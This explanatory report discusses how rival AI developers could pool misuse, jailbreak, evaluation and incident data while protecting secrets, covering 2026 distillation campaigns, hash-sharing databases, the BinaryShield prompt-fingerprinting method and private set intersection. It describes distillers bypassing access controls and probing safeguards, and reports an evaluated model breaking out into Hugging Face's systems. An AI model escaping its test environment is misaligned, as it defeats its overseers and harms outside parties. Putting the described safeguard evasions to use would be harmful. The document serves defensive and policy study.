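# How rival AI developers could pool incident and evaluation data without exposing secrets

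## What AI developers could pool and what each record would give away

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell online access to their AI models, and each keeps records of accounts it has banned for fraud, inputs that got past its safeguards, tests of what new models can do, and things that went wrong. Much of this would help the other companies, because the same people move between services and the models tend to have similar weaknesses. But the companies are competitors, and their records contain customers' words, details of how their defences work, and facts about unreleased products.

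Several tools might ease the conflict between pooling data and protecting secrets. Developers can compare short codes computed from their records without sharing the records. Cryptographic protocols can find the entries that two lists share, or add up figures without disclosing the individual amounts. A protected area of a processor can run a test that neither side can watch, and a trusted body can hold everyone's data and share only what members have agreed to. Banks, airlines and cybersecurity firms have pooled records of fraud, accidents and intrusions for years. AI developers started later, and a series of attacks in 2026 showed how much information each of them lacked.

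### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In adversarial distillation, a company collects outputs from another company's models at scale, in violation of that company's terms of service. In February 2026, three US developers disclosed within eleven days of each other that this was happening to them, and each had different information about it.

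Google reported first, on 12 February, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). It had found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model write out its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises before users see it. The range of questions suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google did not name any company or say how many accounts were involved. It attributed such attacks in general to researchers and private firms around the world, so it is unclear whether this campaign involved the companies that Google's rivals later accused.

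OpenAI, by contrast, named a company. In a memo to a US House committee on the same day, it accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of continuing to copy American models. OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees develop ways round its access restrictions, using third-party routers that disguised where requests came from, according to Seetharaman and Arámburo's report for Reuters. It had also detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences, according to the Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI believed it had evidence of attempts on other US developers' models as well as its own, Defense One (2026) reported.

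Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, gives the fullest account. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It matched network addresses, request metadata and traces of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms confirmed the attribution. The prompts alone would have proved little. One typical example asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights grounded in real data, which is an ordinary office request. The purpose became clear only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

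In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered seven Chinese companies, and its count for Alibaba alone was more than nine times the February total for all three companies.

| Company | Exchanges in Anthropic's February report | Exchanges in its September report | Fraudulent accounts, where Anthropic gave a figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July | nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
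| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July | hundreds in February; 5,380 in a later ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | none given |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count; ran a reseller of access through a shell company | none given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
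| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | more than 1,500 |
| SenseTime | not named | no count; bought transcripts from data vendors | none given |

These counts and attributions are Anthropic's own, and the company has a stake in them, since it used the February post to argue for controls on chip exports to China. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI supported much of Anthropic's account in a joint September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), though they may have relied partly on what the developers told them. The agencies named six companies, five of which are in the table. They said the sixth, StepFun, had drawn on several Claude models, but Anthropic named it in neither of its reports. The agencies did not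 name Xiaomi or SenseTime. They found that the campaigns had targeted Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Gemini and xAI's Grok, and that the companies deliberately divided their activity among providers to avoid detection by any one of them.

In one of Anthropic's cases, Zhipu set out to harvest answers to cybersecurity problems from the top model of another US developer, which Anthropic did not name, and used Claude mainly to grade those answers. Anthropic could therefore see the grading, while the other developer was in a position to see the questions and answers. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body for AI safety and security, made the same point in testimony to Congress, which Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes. He described the necessary information as "distributed amongst a wide array of industry actors" and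 added that worries about antitrust law had kept the FMF's members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

People can spread many kinds of harmful work besides distillation across accounts and providers so that no single provider sees all of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and its 2026 report of the same name both describe groups that appeared to use several AI models.

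### Four kinds of data

Developers could usefully pool four kinds of information. A misuse signal is data suggesting that someone is using an account or prompt for harm, such as an email address, a payment detail or a pattern in the prompts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or in which its security or safeguards failed. The lifetimes in the table are rough estimates inferred from cases like the ones above.

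| Data | Who could use it | How long it stays useful | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse signals | Any provider that the same people might turn to, including cloud companies | Hours to weeks for accounts and network addresses; longer for payment details and reseller networks | Users' identities and words; a developer's customers; the detection rule that raised the alarm |
| Jailbreaks | Developers whose models share the weakness | Until each developer closes the gap; the technique can outlive the exact wording | A hole in the safeguards; the words of whoever found it |
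| Evaluation results | Developers close to the same capability; government testers | Months, until the next generation of models | Unreleased capabilities and launch plans; which safeguards are weak |
| Incident accounts | Developers with similar systems; other possible victims | Years for the lessons, weeks for the technical traces | Legal liability; affected customers; the layout of internal systems |

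Misuse signals go out of date fastest. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A warning held up for a month by legal review will often describe accounts that are no longer in use. Signals about the resellers stay useful for longer. Some of the accounts that served Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a developer that learns to recognise the reseller may catch several of its clients at once.

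These signals are also the most personal of the four. Anthropic used request metadata to trace some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers at the company, and the same sort of metadata could identify an ordinary customer. The person named on an account may also have done nothing wrong. Resellers open accounts with stolen cards and stolen login details, so a shared list of suspicious payment details would include victims of theft. Sharing the conversations is no safer. Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Xiaomi had replayed its users' sessions there. The Xiaomi sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. If Anthropic had given its raw logs to another developer as evidence, it would have exposed those people's data.

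A leaked list of flagged accounts, with dates and reasons, would also come close to revealing a developer's detection rules. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for accounts that use far more than expected for their subscription, and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the stolen data is less useful. They also report that distillers run quality checks to spot such countermeasures. Both defences weaken once distillers know exactly what triggers them.

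A developer that finds a jailbreak can warn the others at once, while the method still works on its own model, or it can fix the problem first and leave them exposed in the meantime. The danger of an early leak is easy to underestimate, because a shared file of working jailbreaks would spare attackers the work of finding them. Anthropic describes a test in which one of the distilling companies sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. Most of them failed, and the company then built a larger attack on the few techniques that had worked.

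The worry with sharing evaluation results is more commercial. When a developer finds that its newest model can help with a biological weapon or break into computer networks, its competitors will soon need to know whether their own models can too. How soon depends on how far behind they are. Just Security reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag between closed models and freely downloadable ones at four to seven months for cyber capabilities in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. A warning is most useful during that lag, but that is also when sharing the result would reveal the most about an unreleased product.

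Safeguard scores carry a different risk, because a leaked comparison across companies would show someone blocked by one model's safeguards which other models to try first. Zhipu gave up on Fable, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, because its cyber safeguards interfered with Zhipu's work. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and to the rival developer's model expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Without such a comparison, they had to find this out by trial and error.

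Incident accounts stay useful the longest, but they can also do the most harm to the contributor. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an outside party had broken into its systems. The intruder turned out to be a model that OpenAI was evaluating. Any developer that runs similar tests would want to know how the model got out and which barriers failed, but prosecutors are interested in the same facts. On 3 August the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it had "unleashed" an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight". A letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, criticized OpenAI for not releasing the relevant logs, raised the possibility of negligence and called for a full investigation. A candid account written for fellow engineers could become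 evidence against OpenAI, as its lawyers would have known.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Pooling incident data is difficult partly because people mean several different things by telling others about an incident. The FMF tried to separate these meanings in its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*.

Information sharing, in its terms, is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. It is usually voluntary, runs in several directions, and does not require an incident to have occurred. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority after an event that meets set criteria, normally because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, often within hours and with incomplete facts. In a case like the one at Hugging Face, cutting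 off the model's access would be response, notifying a government agency would be reporting, and explaining to other developers why the test environment failed to contain the model would be sharing.

The same facts can be harmless to share through one channel and damaging through another. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report, companies "will rationally limit what they share". It wants near misses and other minor events to go through voluntary channels, with mandatory reports reserved for events above a clear threshold. That would suit its members, who would have to write the reports, but it could also help the authority receiving them, which may overlook serious events if it receives every anomaly. However, a voluntary channel leaves each company to decide which of its own near misses were minor.

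In March 2025, the FMF's members signed a voluntary agreement that covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Jailbreaks, misuse signals and evaluation results fit these categories fairly well. Incident accounts have no category of their own, so a member would have to present one as a lesson about a vulnerability or a threat.

### What a protocol hides and what its answer reveals

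Suppose two developers agree to compare their lists of suspicious email addresses, and want to learn only which addresses are on both. Whether a method is safe enough depends first on how they expect each other to behave. A semi-honest participant follows the procedure but tries to work out the rest of the other list from the messages it receives. A malicious participant also cheats, for example by sending malformed messages to provoke a revealing reply, or by padding its own list with the addresses of people it has no reason to suspect.

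Protocols that withstand only semi-honest participants are usually faster and simpler than those that withstand malicious ones. They may be enough for companies that have signed a contract and expect an audit, though a company can have a dishonest employee or an intruder on its network. Protection against malicious participants can force everyone to follow the protocol, but it can't establish by itself that an address on a list belongs to a suspected fraudster.

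Cryptographers judge such protocols against an imaginary trusted helper. Each participant gives the helper its data in private, and the helper works out the agreed answer, announces it and forgets everything else. A protocol is secure if participants can learn no more from it than they would have learned from the helper. This is a strong guarantee, but it doesn't cover what people can deduce from the answer, which the helper would have given them anyway.

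A pooled total can reveal a developer's figure even if the protocol that computes it is flawless. Suppose developer A had 40 serious jailbreaks last month and developer B had 25, and they compute the total, 65. Developer A can subtract its own 40 to get B's exact figure. With six developers, each learns only the sum of the other five, unless five of them share their figures to work out the sixth's. Publishing repeated totals can also reveal a figure. If five members publish a total of 210 for March, then publish 260 for the same month after a sixth joins, anyone can work out that the new member contributed 50. Adding random noise to the published totals can make these subtractions less exact, but it also makes the totals less accurate.

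The comparison of email addresses has the same problem. From a match, each developer learns that the other has flagged the same person, who was therefore probably the other's customer. That disclosure is intended if the purpose is to stop a fraudster. But even if the protocol worked as designed, a developer could fill its list with the addresses of a rival's likely business clients and learn which of them the rival considered suspicious. The developers can limit the damage by capping list length or asking for evidence for each entry. They have less control over what outsiders infer when the developers act on the matches. A reseller that loses accounts at three companies on the same afternoon can guess that the companies have compared lists.

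## Fingerprints that let others recognise a harmful prompt

A developer that catches a harmful prompt could warn its competitors without sending them the text. It would compute a fingerprint, a short code derived from the prompt, and send only that. The others would compute codes for the prompts in their own logs and look for a match. Developers could do the same with files, email addresses and payment details. But a code that can recognise reworded copies of a prompt also carries more information about what the prompt said.

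### Exact hashes and how to reverse them by guessing

The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash. A function such as SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to run the function backwards. Security firms have long exchanged hashes of known malware so that others can recognise identical files.

Any change to a prompt scrambles its hash. The hashes of "explain how to pick this lock" and "explain how to open this lock" agree in only about half their bits, as two random codes would. An attacker can avoid an exact match by changing a single word. A developer can remove spaces and capital letters before hashing, but a synonym would still change the hash. A list of exact hashes would have missed nearly all the reworded requests in Anthropic's distillation case. Exact hashes still suit things that attackers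 reuse unchanged, such as a malicious file or a jailbreak copied whole from a forum.

Developers could also compare lists of suspects using hashed email addresses and phone numbers, which stay the same from one service to the next, but hashing hides them badly because there are too few possibilities. A ten-digit phone number has at most ten billion possible values, and one modern graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes a second. Anyone who receives a list of hashed phone numbers can hash every possible number and find the matches within seconds. Email addresses are more varied, but a guesser can start with addresses from past data leaks, or combine common names with common domains. A competitor could hash its own list of sales prospects and look for matches.

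Websites protect stored passwords by adding a different random value, called a salt, to each one before hashing it, so an attacker has to guess each password separately. Companies comparing lists can't do this, because the same entry would give each of them a different hash. They have to share one value. If that value is a secret key, an outsider who steals the list can't test guesses against it, but every participant still can. Slower hash functions make each guess take longer, though AI developers have more computing power than almost anyone. Companies that distrust one another would do better with private set intersection, which finds the shared entries without handing over hashes that the other side can keep testing guesses against.

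### The GIFCT database

Image-sharing services faced the problem of small changes long before AI developers did, since cropping or recompressing a picture changes its exact hash. They adopted perceptual hashes, which give similar pictures similar codes. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, shrinks an image to a small greyscale version, takes 256 measurements of its broad patterns of light and dark, and records each as a bit showing whether it is above or below the median. Resizing the picture leaves most of those bits unchanged. A program compares two codes by counting the positions at which they differ. This count is called the Hamming distance, and for 0110 and 0011 it is two. GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* notes that perceptual hashes usually take more computing power to produce and compare than exact ones.

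GIFCT, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, is a non-profit that four technology companies founded in 2017. It runs a shared database of both kinds of hash. A member that finds terrorist material computes its hash, labels the hash under a common scheme and uploads it without the material or any user data. Other members check their users' uploads against the database. When a member finds a match, a person there reviews the upload, and the company then applies its own rules.

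By the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the forum had 39 members and about 2.4 million hashes. Anthropic joined that year, but GIFCT does not list it among the companies connected to the database. X, a founding member, left the same year. The hashes represented about 408,000 distinct items, nearly all of them images and videos. Members added about 123,500 hashes during the year, but GIFCT (2025) had already reported 408,000 items for the end of 2024, so much of the new material was probably altered copies of old material. One killing, which the attackers filmed in Udaipur, India, in 2022, accounts for 119,764 hashes. If images and videos need this many hashes, prompts may need more, because anyone can reword them.

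GIFCT publishes no error rate. Members had left feedback on about 2% of the hashes, nearly all of it agreeing with the label, which could mean the entries are accurate or few people check them. About three-quarters of the entries labelled by type of behaviour concern the glorification of terrorist acts. This is hard to judge without context, since a news report and a propaganda channel can use the same footage. Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding hash list sizes* makes the general point that context often decides whether such content breaks the rules. The hash carries none of that context, and the company that uploaded it may since have deleted the original under its privacy rules.

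Outsiders can't inspect the database either. It originally covered only groups on the UN's Al-Qaida and ISIL sanctions list, which critics saw as a bias towards Islamist material. GIFCT has broadened its criteria in stages since 2019, and it said it would implement an outside working group's proposals for improving the database's transparency and accuracy. GIFCT requires its members to let users appeal against their decisions, but its report describes no way for a user to challenge the hash itself. A person could win an appeal at one company while the same hash keeps producing matches at the others.

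The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, keeps much closer control over its hashes of child sexual abuse images. IWF's *All-time hash data* records that its own assessors examined 514,831 images and videos in 2025, with a separate team reviewing their work. Central grading works well when the picture alone is usually enough to classify it. A suspicious prompt is more like terrorist footage in that it needs context, because a security researcher and a criminal may type the same words.

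### Lantern

Lantern, which the industry's Tech Coalition launched in 2023 to fight child sexual exploitation, goes beyond hashes. Its members also exchange web addresses, keywords and details of accounts, and BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, notes that a signal can include someone's name, date of birth or contact information. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 31 companies belonged by the end of 2025, three of them financial institutions, and they shared 983,602 signals that year:

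| Type of signal | Shared in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 |
| Hashes | 369,230 |
| Keywords and generative-AI prompts | 32,729 |
| Pieces of account information | 6,941 |

So Lantern already carries some prompts, though the Tech Coalition doesn't separate them from the keywords. The 5,641 signals it classes as AI-related were all web addresses, most commonly of services that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

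Members reported acting against about 31,500 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content in 2025 because of signals from others. In one case, Meta shared what it had found while investigating a man whom the police suspected of producing abuse material. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the signals to find 18 accounts linked to suspected sales or purchases of such material. The Tech Coalition says these payments would otherwise have been difficult to identify. Each company could see only part of the activity, Meta the conversations and Block the payments, and two AI developers may be in the same position with a distillation campaign.

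Sharing more signals did not produce more results. Nearly half of the two million signals shared since launch came in 2025, but only about a fifth of the accounts that members have acted against date from that year. This comparison is rough because members report outcomes voluntarily and have changed how they count them. Still, the Tech Coalition says a decline in account information is a problem, and it wants members to send several data points about each offender and focus on recent events. A few thousand recent account details may be more useful than hundreds of thousands of links, but they are also the data that expose people most.

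Lantern's main protection against mistakes is human review. A company must check a signal by hand before uploading it, and the recipient must establish a breach of its own rules before acting. BSR warned that laws could pressure companies to act on every signal they receive, which could lead them to act automatically. No one knows how often reviewers make mistakes. Members deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, some because of retention schedules, but the Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each deletion, so nobody can count how many were errors.

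Lantern is also closed to researchers, charities and governments, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. There is a case for some secrecy because, as BSR pointed out, publishing details could help offenders manipulate the system. Members must assess appeals carefully, but the Tech Coalition doesn't describe any way to appeal to Lantern as a whole. Someone who loses accounts at two companies may have to appeal to each without knowing that the same signal prompted both investigations.

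### How BinaryShield turns a prompt into a fingerprint

Perceptual hashes are used to match pictures that look alike. Three Microsoft researchers have built an equivalent for prompts, a code used to match texts that mean the same thing. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes the method, which is designed to let separate AI services inside one company warn each other about attacks when privacy rules forbid them to share users' prompts. The method has five steps.

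1. **Redact.** Software replaces names, account numbers and other identifying details with placeholders. A request to transfer money out of someone's account would keep its wording, with general labels in place of the sum, the person's name and the account number.
2. **Embed.** A language model converts the redacted text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In the main tests the list had 768 numbers.
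3. **Keep only the signs.** Each positive number becomes a 1 and every other number becomes a 0, which leaves 768 bits.
4. **Flip some bits at random.** The program keeps each bit with probability p and otherwise reverses it.
5. **Compare.** Other services fingerprint their own logs in the same way and look for codes within a chosen Hamming distance. They report back only how many matches they found.

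The fourth step borrows from a survey technique of the 1960s called randomised response. People asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question give a true answer with some known probability and a false one otherwise, so no single answer proves anything about the person who gave it. In BinaryShield a setting called α controls the noise:

p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

With α = 2, e^α is about 7.39, so p is 7.39 divided by 8.39, or about 0.88. Each bit has a 12% chance of flipping, so about 92 of the 768 will flip.

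Because both services add noise, even two copies of the same prompt will get different fingerprints. At this setting, those fingerprints would differ in about 161 bits on average, compared with about 384 for two random codes. A cut-off between these two numbers separates related prompts from unrelated ones. In one test, the best cut-off was 276.

### How well it recognised reworded attacks

To test the method, Gill and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, alter real attack prompts from a public collection, either by replacing one to 20 words with synonyms or by paraphrasing the whole prompt. Each attack and its altered version formed a matching pair, and an equal number of pairs of unrelated harmless prompts served as non-matches. They compared the method with SimHash, an older technique for finding near-duplicate web pages that depends much more on exact wording.

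BinaryShield and SimHash were both almost perfect when up to ten words were changed. On full paraphrases, BinaryShield had an F1 score of 0.94 and SimHash 0.77. F1 combines precision (the share of reported matches that are real) with recall (the share of real matches that the method finds). BinaryShield's precision was 0.92 and its recall 0.95. These results are for α = 2. At α = 0.25, the noise flips about 336 bits, and BinaryShield's F1 score fell to 0.65.

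A second test was closer to a search through a company's logs. The researchers hid the paraphrased attacks among real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, for a total of 100,000 entries. They then searched for the paraphrase of each original attack. BinaryShield ranked the right entry first 79.2% of the time and in the top five 92.9% of the time. The rates for full embeddings, which have no privacy protection, were 85.3% and 96.5%, so discarding everything but the signs and then adding noise lowered the first-place rate by only about six percentage points. BinaryShield was also 38 times faster.

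This is good evidence that a short, noisy code is enough to recognise a reworded prompt, but weaker evidence that it would work against real attackers. GPT-4o paraphrased the prompts without trying to evade the fingerprint, and all of them were in English. An attacker with access to the same embedding model could keep rewording a prompt until its code no longer matched the original's.

Rivals would also have to agree on that model. The search test used an OpenAI model, which other developers could run only by sending their suspicious prompts to OpenAI. An openly available model, like the one Gill and colleagues used in other tests, avoids this problem, but attackers can get a copy to practise on.

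### What the recipient could work out

BinaryShield's design assumes an attacker who sends prompts from outside and never sees a fingerprint. That assumption is sensible when services within one company share fingerprints, but when competitors share them, the main concern is the company that receives them.

A rival that suspects a fingerprint came from a particular prompt can embed that prompt, keep the signs and compare the result with the fingerprint. About 92 bits will differ if the guess is right, rarely more than 120, whereas an unrelated guess will probably differ in hundreds. The same guessing attack recovers hashed phone numbers, but here a near miss also produces a close match. More noise would make guessing harder, but it would equally hinder the honest search for attacks, which relies on the same comparison.

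Gill and colleagues describe the noise as a form of differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one record. A number called the privacy budget sets this limit. With a budget of 1, any output is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely for one record as for another. Researchers usually consider budgets in the low single digits to give meaningful protection.

The paper presents α as the privacy budget for each bit and says that the method puts a strong mathematical bound on the privacy loss of each fingerprint, but it never adds up the budgets across bits. If two prompts' codes differ in all 768 bits, the total budget at α = 2 is 1,536. This allows one prompt to be up to e^1,536 times likelier than the other to have produced a given fingerprint, a number with more than 600 digits. If the codes differ in only 100 bits, the total is 200, which is still too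 large to be a practical limit.

Here is the trade-off across the settings Gill and colleagues tested. The search results come from 50,000 entries and a different embedding model. Based on the storage figures, that model's fingerprints seem to have been 3,072 bits long, so the corresponding budgets would be four times as large.

| α | Bits flipped out of 768 | F1 on paraphrases | Right entry ranked first in the search test | Worst-case budget for 768 bits |
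|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 336 | 0.65 | not reported | 192 |
| 1 | 207 | about 0.80 | 44% | 768 |
| 1.5 | 140 | 0.90 | 73% | 1,152 |
| 2 | 92 | 0.94 | about 80% | 1,536 |
| 3 | 36 | 0.95 | not reported | 2,304 |

Even the noisiest setting in the table offers almost no formal privacy guarantee. A total budget of 8 would mean setting α at about 0.01 and flipping 382 of the 768 bits, which would make the result practically random. Gill and colleagues leave the choice of budget to each organisation's privacy team, but suggest an α of 2 to 2.5 for sharing inside an organisation that already has strict security policies. Competitors have no such common policies. They could add more noise to compensate, but the table shows how quickly searches stop working as noise increases.

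Fingerprinting the same prompt repeatedly weakens the protection further. If a service fingerprints a prompt five times with fresh noise, a recipient that knows the five fingerprints belong together can take the majority value of each bit. At α = 2, this would reduce the number of wrong bits from about 92 to about 11. A service could avoid this by computing one fingerprint per prompt and reusing it, but near-identical prompts from a large campaign would still help the recipient average out the noise.

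A prompt may be unreadable in practice even if the formal guarantee is weak. Researchers have, however, recovered text from full embeddings. Gill and colleagues cite work by Li, Xu and Song in 2023 and by Tragoudaras and colleagues in 2025 on embedding inversion, in which a language model learns to generate the original sentence from its embedding. Gill and colleagues argue that keeping only the signs makes this much harder and that the noise makes it practically impossible, but they acknowledge that they did not test resistance to reconstruction. Their search results give some reason to doubt the argument. If the fingerprint finds paraphrases nearly as well as the full embedding does, it has kept much of the meaning, and a model trained on noisy fingerprints might recover at least the gist.

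A recipient may be able to identify a prompt's author without seeing the text. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (September 2026), Pham, Sheils and colleagues tested whether an AI company could recognise its users from anonymised prompts. They used two public collections of conversations, one with coding assistants and one of general chats from WildChat, and treated the most recent quarter of each as anonymous. They embedded every conversation and matched the anonymous ones to the most similar older ones, whose authors they knew.

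Using the most recent records, the method correctly linked at least one conversation to its author for 50 to 75% of the coding users who were in the older records, and for up to about 10% of the general chat users. At these settings it also wrongly matched as many as 10% of the users who were not in the records. The coding result is based on only about 30 people, but random guessing never exceeded 5% for coding users or 1% for general chat users. Redacting names and organisations or rewriting the prompts in a uniform style barely protected users, because a single recognisable conversation is enough to identify someone.

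Pham and colleagues gave their attacker full embeddings of whole conversations. BinaryShield shares only noisy codes of single prompts, so it would probably protect users better, though how much better is unknown. The attack also needs a history of conversations from people the attacker can identify, some of whom use both services, and another AI developer would have that. Innocent users would bear most of the risk, because an ordinary prompt that a filter flagged by mistake may describe someone's job, project or illness, while a jailbreak copied from a forum reveals little about the person who pasted it.

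### False matches in a large log

Neither of BinaryShield's tests reproduces the first problem an analyst would face, which is that real matches are rare. Half of all pairs in the paraphrase test were real matches, while almost none would be in a company's logs.

From the published scores, I estimate that the method wrongly matched roughly 8.3% of the unrelated pairs in the test. A recall of 0.95 means that it found 95 of every 100 real pairs. With a precision of 0.92, those 95 were 92% of all the matches it reported, so about 8.3 matches were false. The test contained as many unrelated pairs as real ones, so there were about 8.3 false matches for every 100 unrelated pairs.

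Suppose a developer receives one fingerprint and searches a million logged prompts, 100 of which are variants of the attack. At the same cut-off, it would find about 95 of them, along with about 82,600 false matches. Only about one match in 870 would be real. Human reviewers like those Lantern relies on could not check that many matches for every warning.

An operator would choose a stricter cut-off than the one that scored best on balanced pairs, and accept missing more variants. But to get even as many true matches as false ones, it would need to cut the false-match rate from about 8% to about 0.01% without losing any of the 95 true matches. Reducing the noise wouldn't be enough, because at α = 3 there were still 36 false matches among roughly 1,000 unrelated pairs, or nearly 4%. The real rate could also be higher or lower, because each unrelated pair in the test consisted of two harmless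 prompts, while a real search would compare an attack with harmless prompts.

The search among 100,000 entries made that comparison, but it doesn't supply the missing figure. Every attack had a true counterpart in the log, and the program only had to rank the entries by similarity. A developer that receives a warning doesn't know whether the attack ever reached its service, and the search would return a closest entry even if it hadn't.

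Developers could reduce false alarms by looking at accounts instead of single prompts. An ordinary account with 50 prompts might match a given fingerprint about four times by chance, while an account sending 50 variants of the harmful prompt would match about 47 times. The gap would be smaller in practice, since people return to the same subjects and one false match makes another more likely. BinaryShield's design also attaches details such as the user's region and the tools the AI used, so that a match on several of them is stronger evidence. Gill and colleagues couldn't test this because no public data of that kind exists.

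Account-level patterns would matter most for detecting distillation. Even a perfect fingerprint of the data-analyst prompt from Anthropic's February report would also match prompts from legitimate analysts. To find the same campaign on their own services, other developers would also need to compare the network addresses and other identifiers that link its accounts, which a plain hash protects least.

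## Private set intersection: finding the entries two lists share

Private set intersection (PSI) lets two parties find the entries their lists share while revealing nothing else about the lists except their sizes. A party that wants to test more guesses afterwards needs the other to take part in a new run, whereas it could test guesses against a list of hashes on its own.

There seems to be no public record of an AI developer using PSI to compare misuse signals, so this use remains a proposal. But the technique is well established. Google has used it to measure advertising and to warn people about leaked passwords, and Meta has published its own matching protocols. At least two members of the Frontier Model Forum therefore have engineers who know how to build such a system.

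### Masking both lists with secret exponents

*On Deploying Secure Computing* (Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's advertising system, which uses the same mathematics as Diffie–Hellman key exchange, the method browsers and websites use to agree on encryption keys. Each party picks a secret exponent. Raising a number to one exponent and then the other gives the same result in either order, so (x^a)^b = (x^b)^a. Two labs can therefore mask every entry with both exponents and get identical codes for identical entries, though neither lab knows the other's exponent.

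Suppose lab A wants to know which of its banned email addresses lab B has also banned.

1. Both labs turn each address into a number with the same public hash function.
2. Each lab raises its own numbers to its secret exponent and sends the results to the other.
3. Lab B raises the numbers it received to its own exponent and returns them in the same order. Lab A does the same to B's numbers, but keeps the results.
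4. Lab A looks for numbers that appear on both finished lists.

In a toy version, lab A's two addresses hash to 2 and 3, and its secret exponent is 3. Lab B's addresses hash to 3 and 4, and its secret exponent is 5. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means dividing each result by 23 and keeping the remainder. For example, 3³ is 27, which leaves a remainder of 4.

| Lab | Hash of the address | After the lab's own exponent | After both exponents |
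|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| A | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 12 | 3 |

Lab A's finished list is 16 and 12, and lab B's is 12 and 3. Only 12 is on both, so both labs have the address that hashes to 3. The 12 in the third column is a coincidence and doesn't affect the result, because the labs compare only the last column.

The numbers in this example are too small to keep the lists secret. Lab A knows that its own 3 matched and that B sent the matching entry as 13. It can raise 3 to one exponent after another until it gets 13, which happens on the fifth attempt. Once it has B's exponent, it can mask any address and check whether the result was in B's message. Google's system uses a standard 256-bit elliptic curve, which offers about 10^77 possible exponents. Finding the right one would take an ordinary computer around 10^38 steps, even with the best known shortcuts.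 A large quantum computer could break this protection, so a lab that kept the messages might be able to test guesses against them years later.

### Banned accounts or all customers

If both labs enter only accounts they have already banned, a match can link two investigations, but it can't lead either lab to an account it has missed. To find missed accounts, lab A could enter its banned accounts and lab B its whole customer list. If only B receives the matches, B learns which of its customers A has banned, and A learns only the length of B's list.

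Computing cost is not much of an obstacle to either design. In the tests by Ion and colleagues, a run with 100,000 entries on each side took 74 seconds of processing on one core of a desktop computer. The parties exchanged about 8 MB of data, and the run cost less than a tenth of a US cent. These figures include an extra step for adding up customers' spending, which a plain comparison wouldn't need.

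In February, Anthropic described a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Comparing lists of that length would take about 15 seconds. The work grows in proportion to their length, so even two lists of 100 million accounts would need about 21 hours on one core and 8 GB of traffic. Google's system typically handled that much in a day with each partner.

The harder problem is recognizing the same person in both labs' records. A reseller that uses a different email address with every provider will never match on email. The labs could also compare phone numbers and payment details, and Meta published a protocol that matches records on several identifiers at once. But *Beyond the Output* (Raguso, Falzon and colleagues, 2026) found that the protocol discloses enough beyond the matches for one side to partly reconstruct the other's records after a single run. Meta's developers acknowledged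 the leak and said that no production system was using the protocol.

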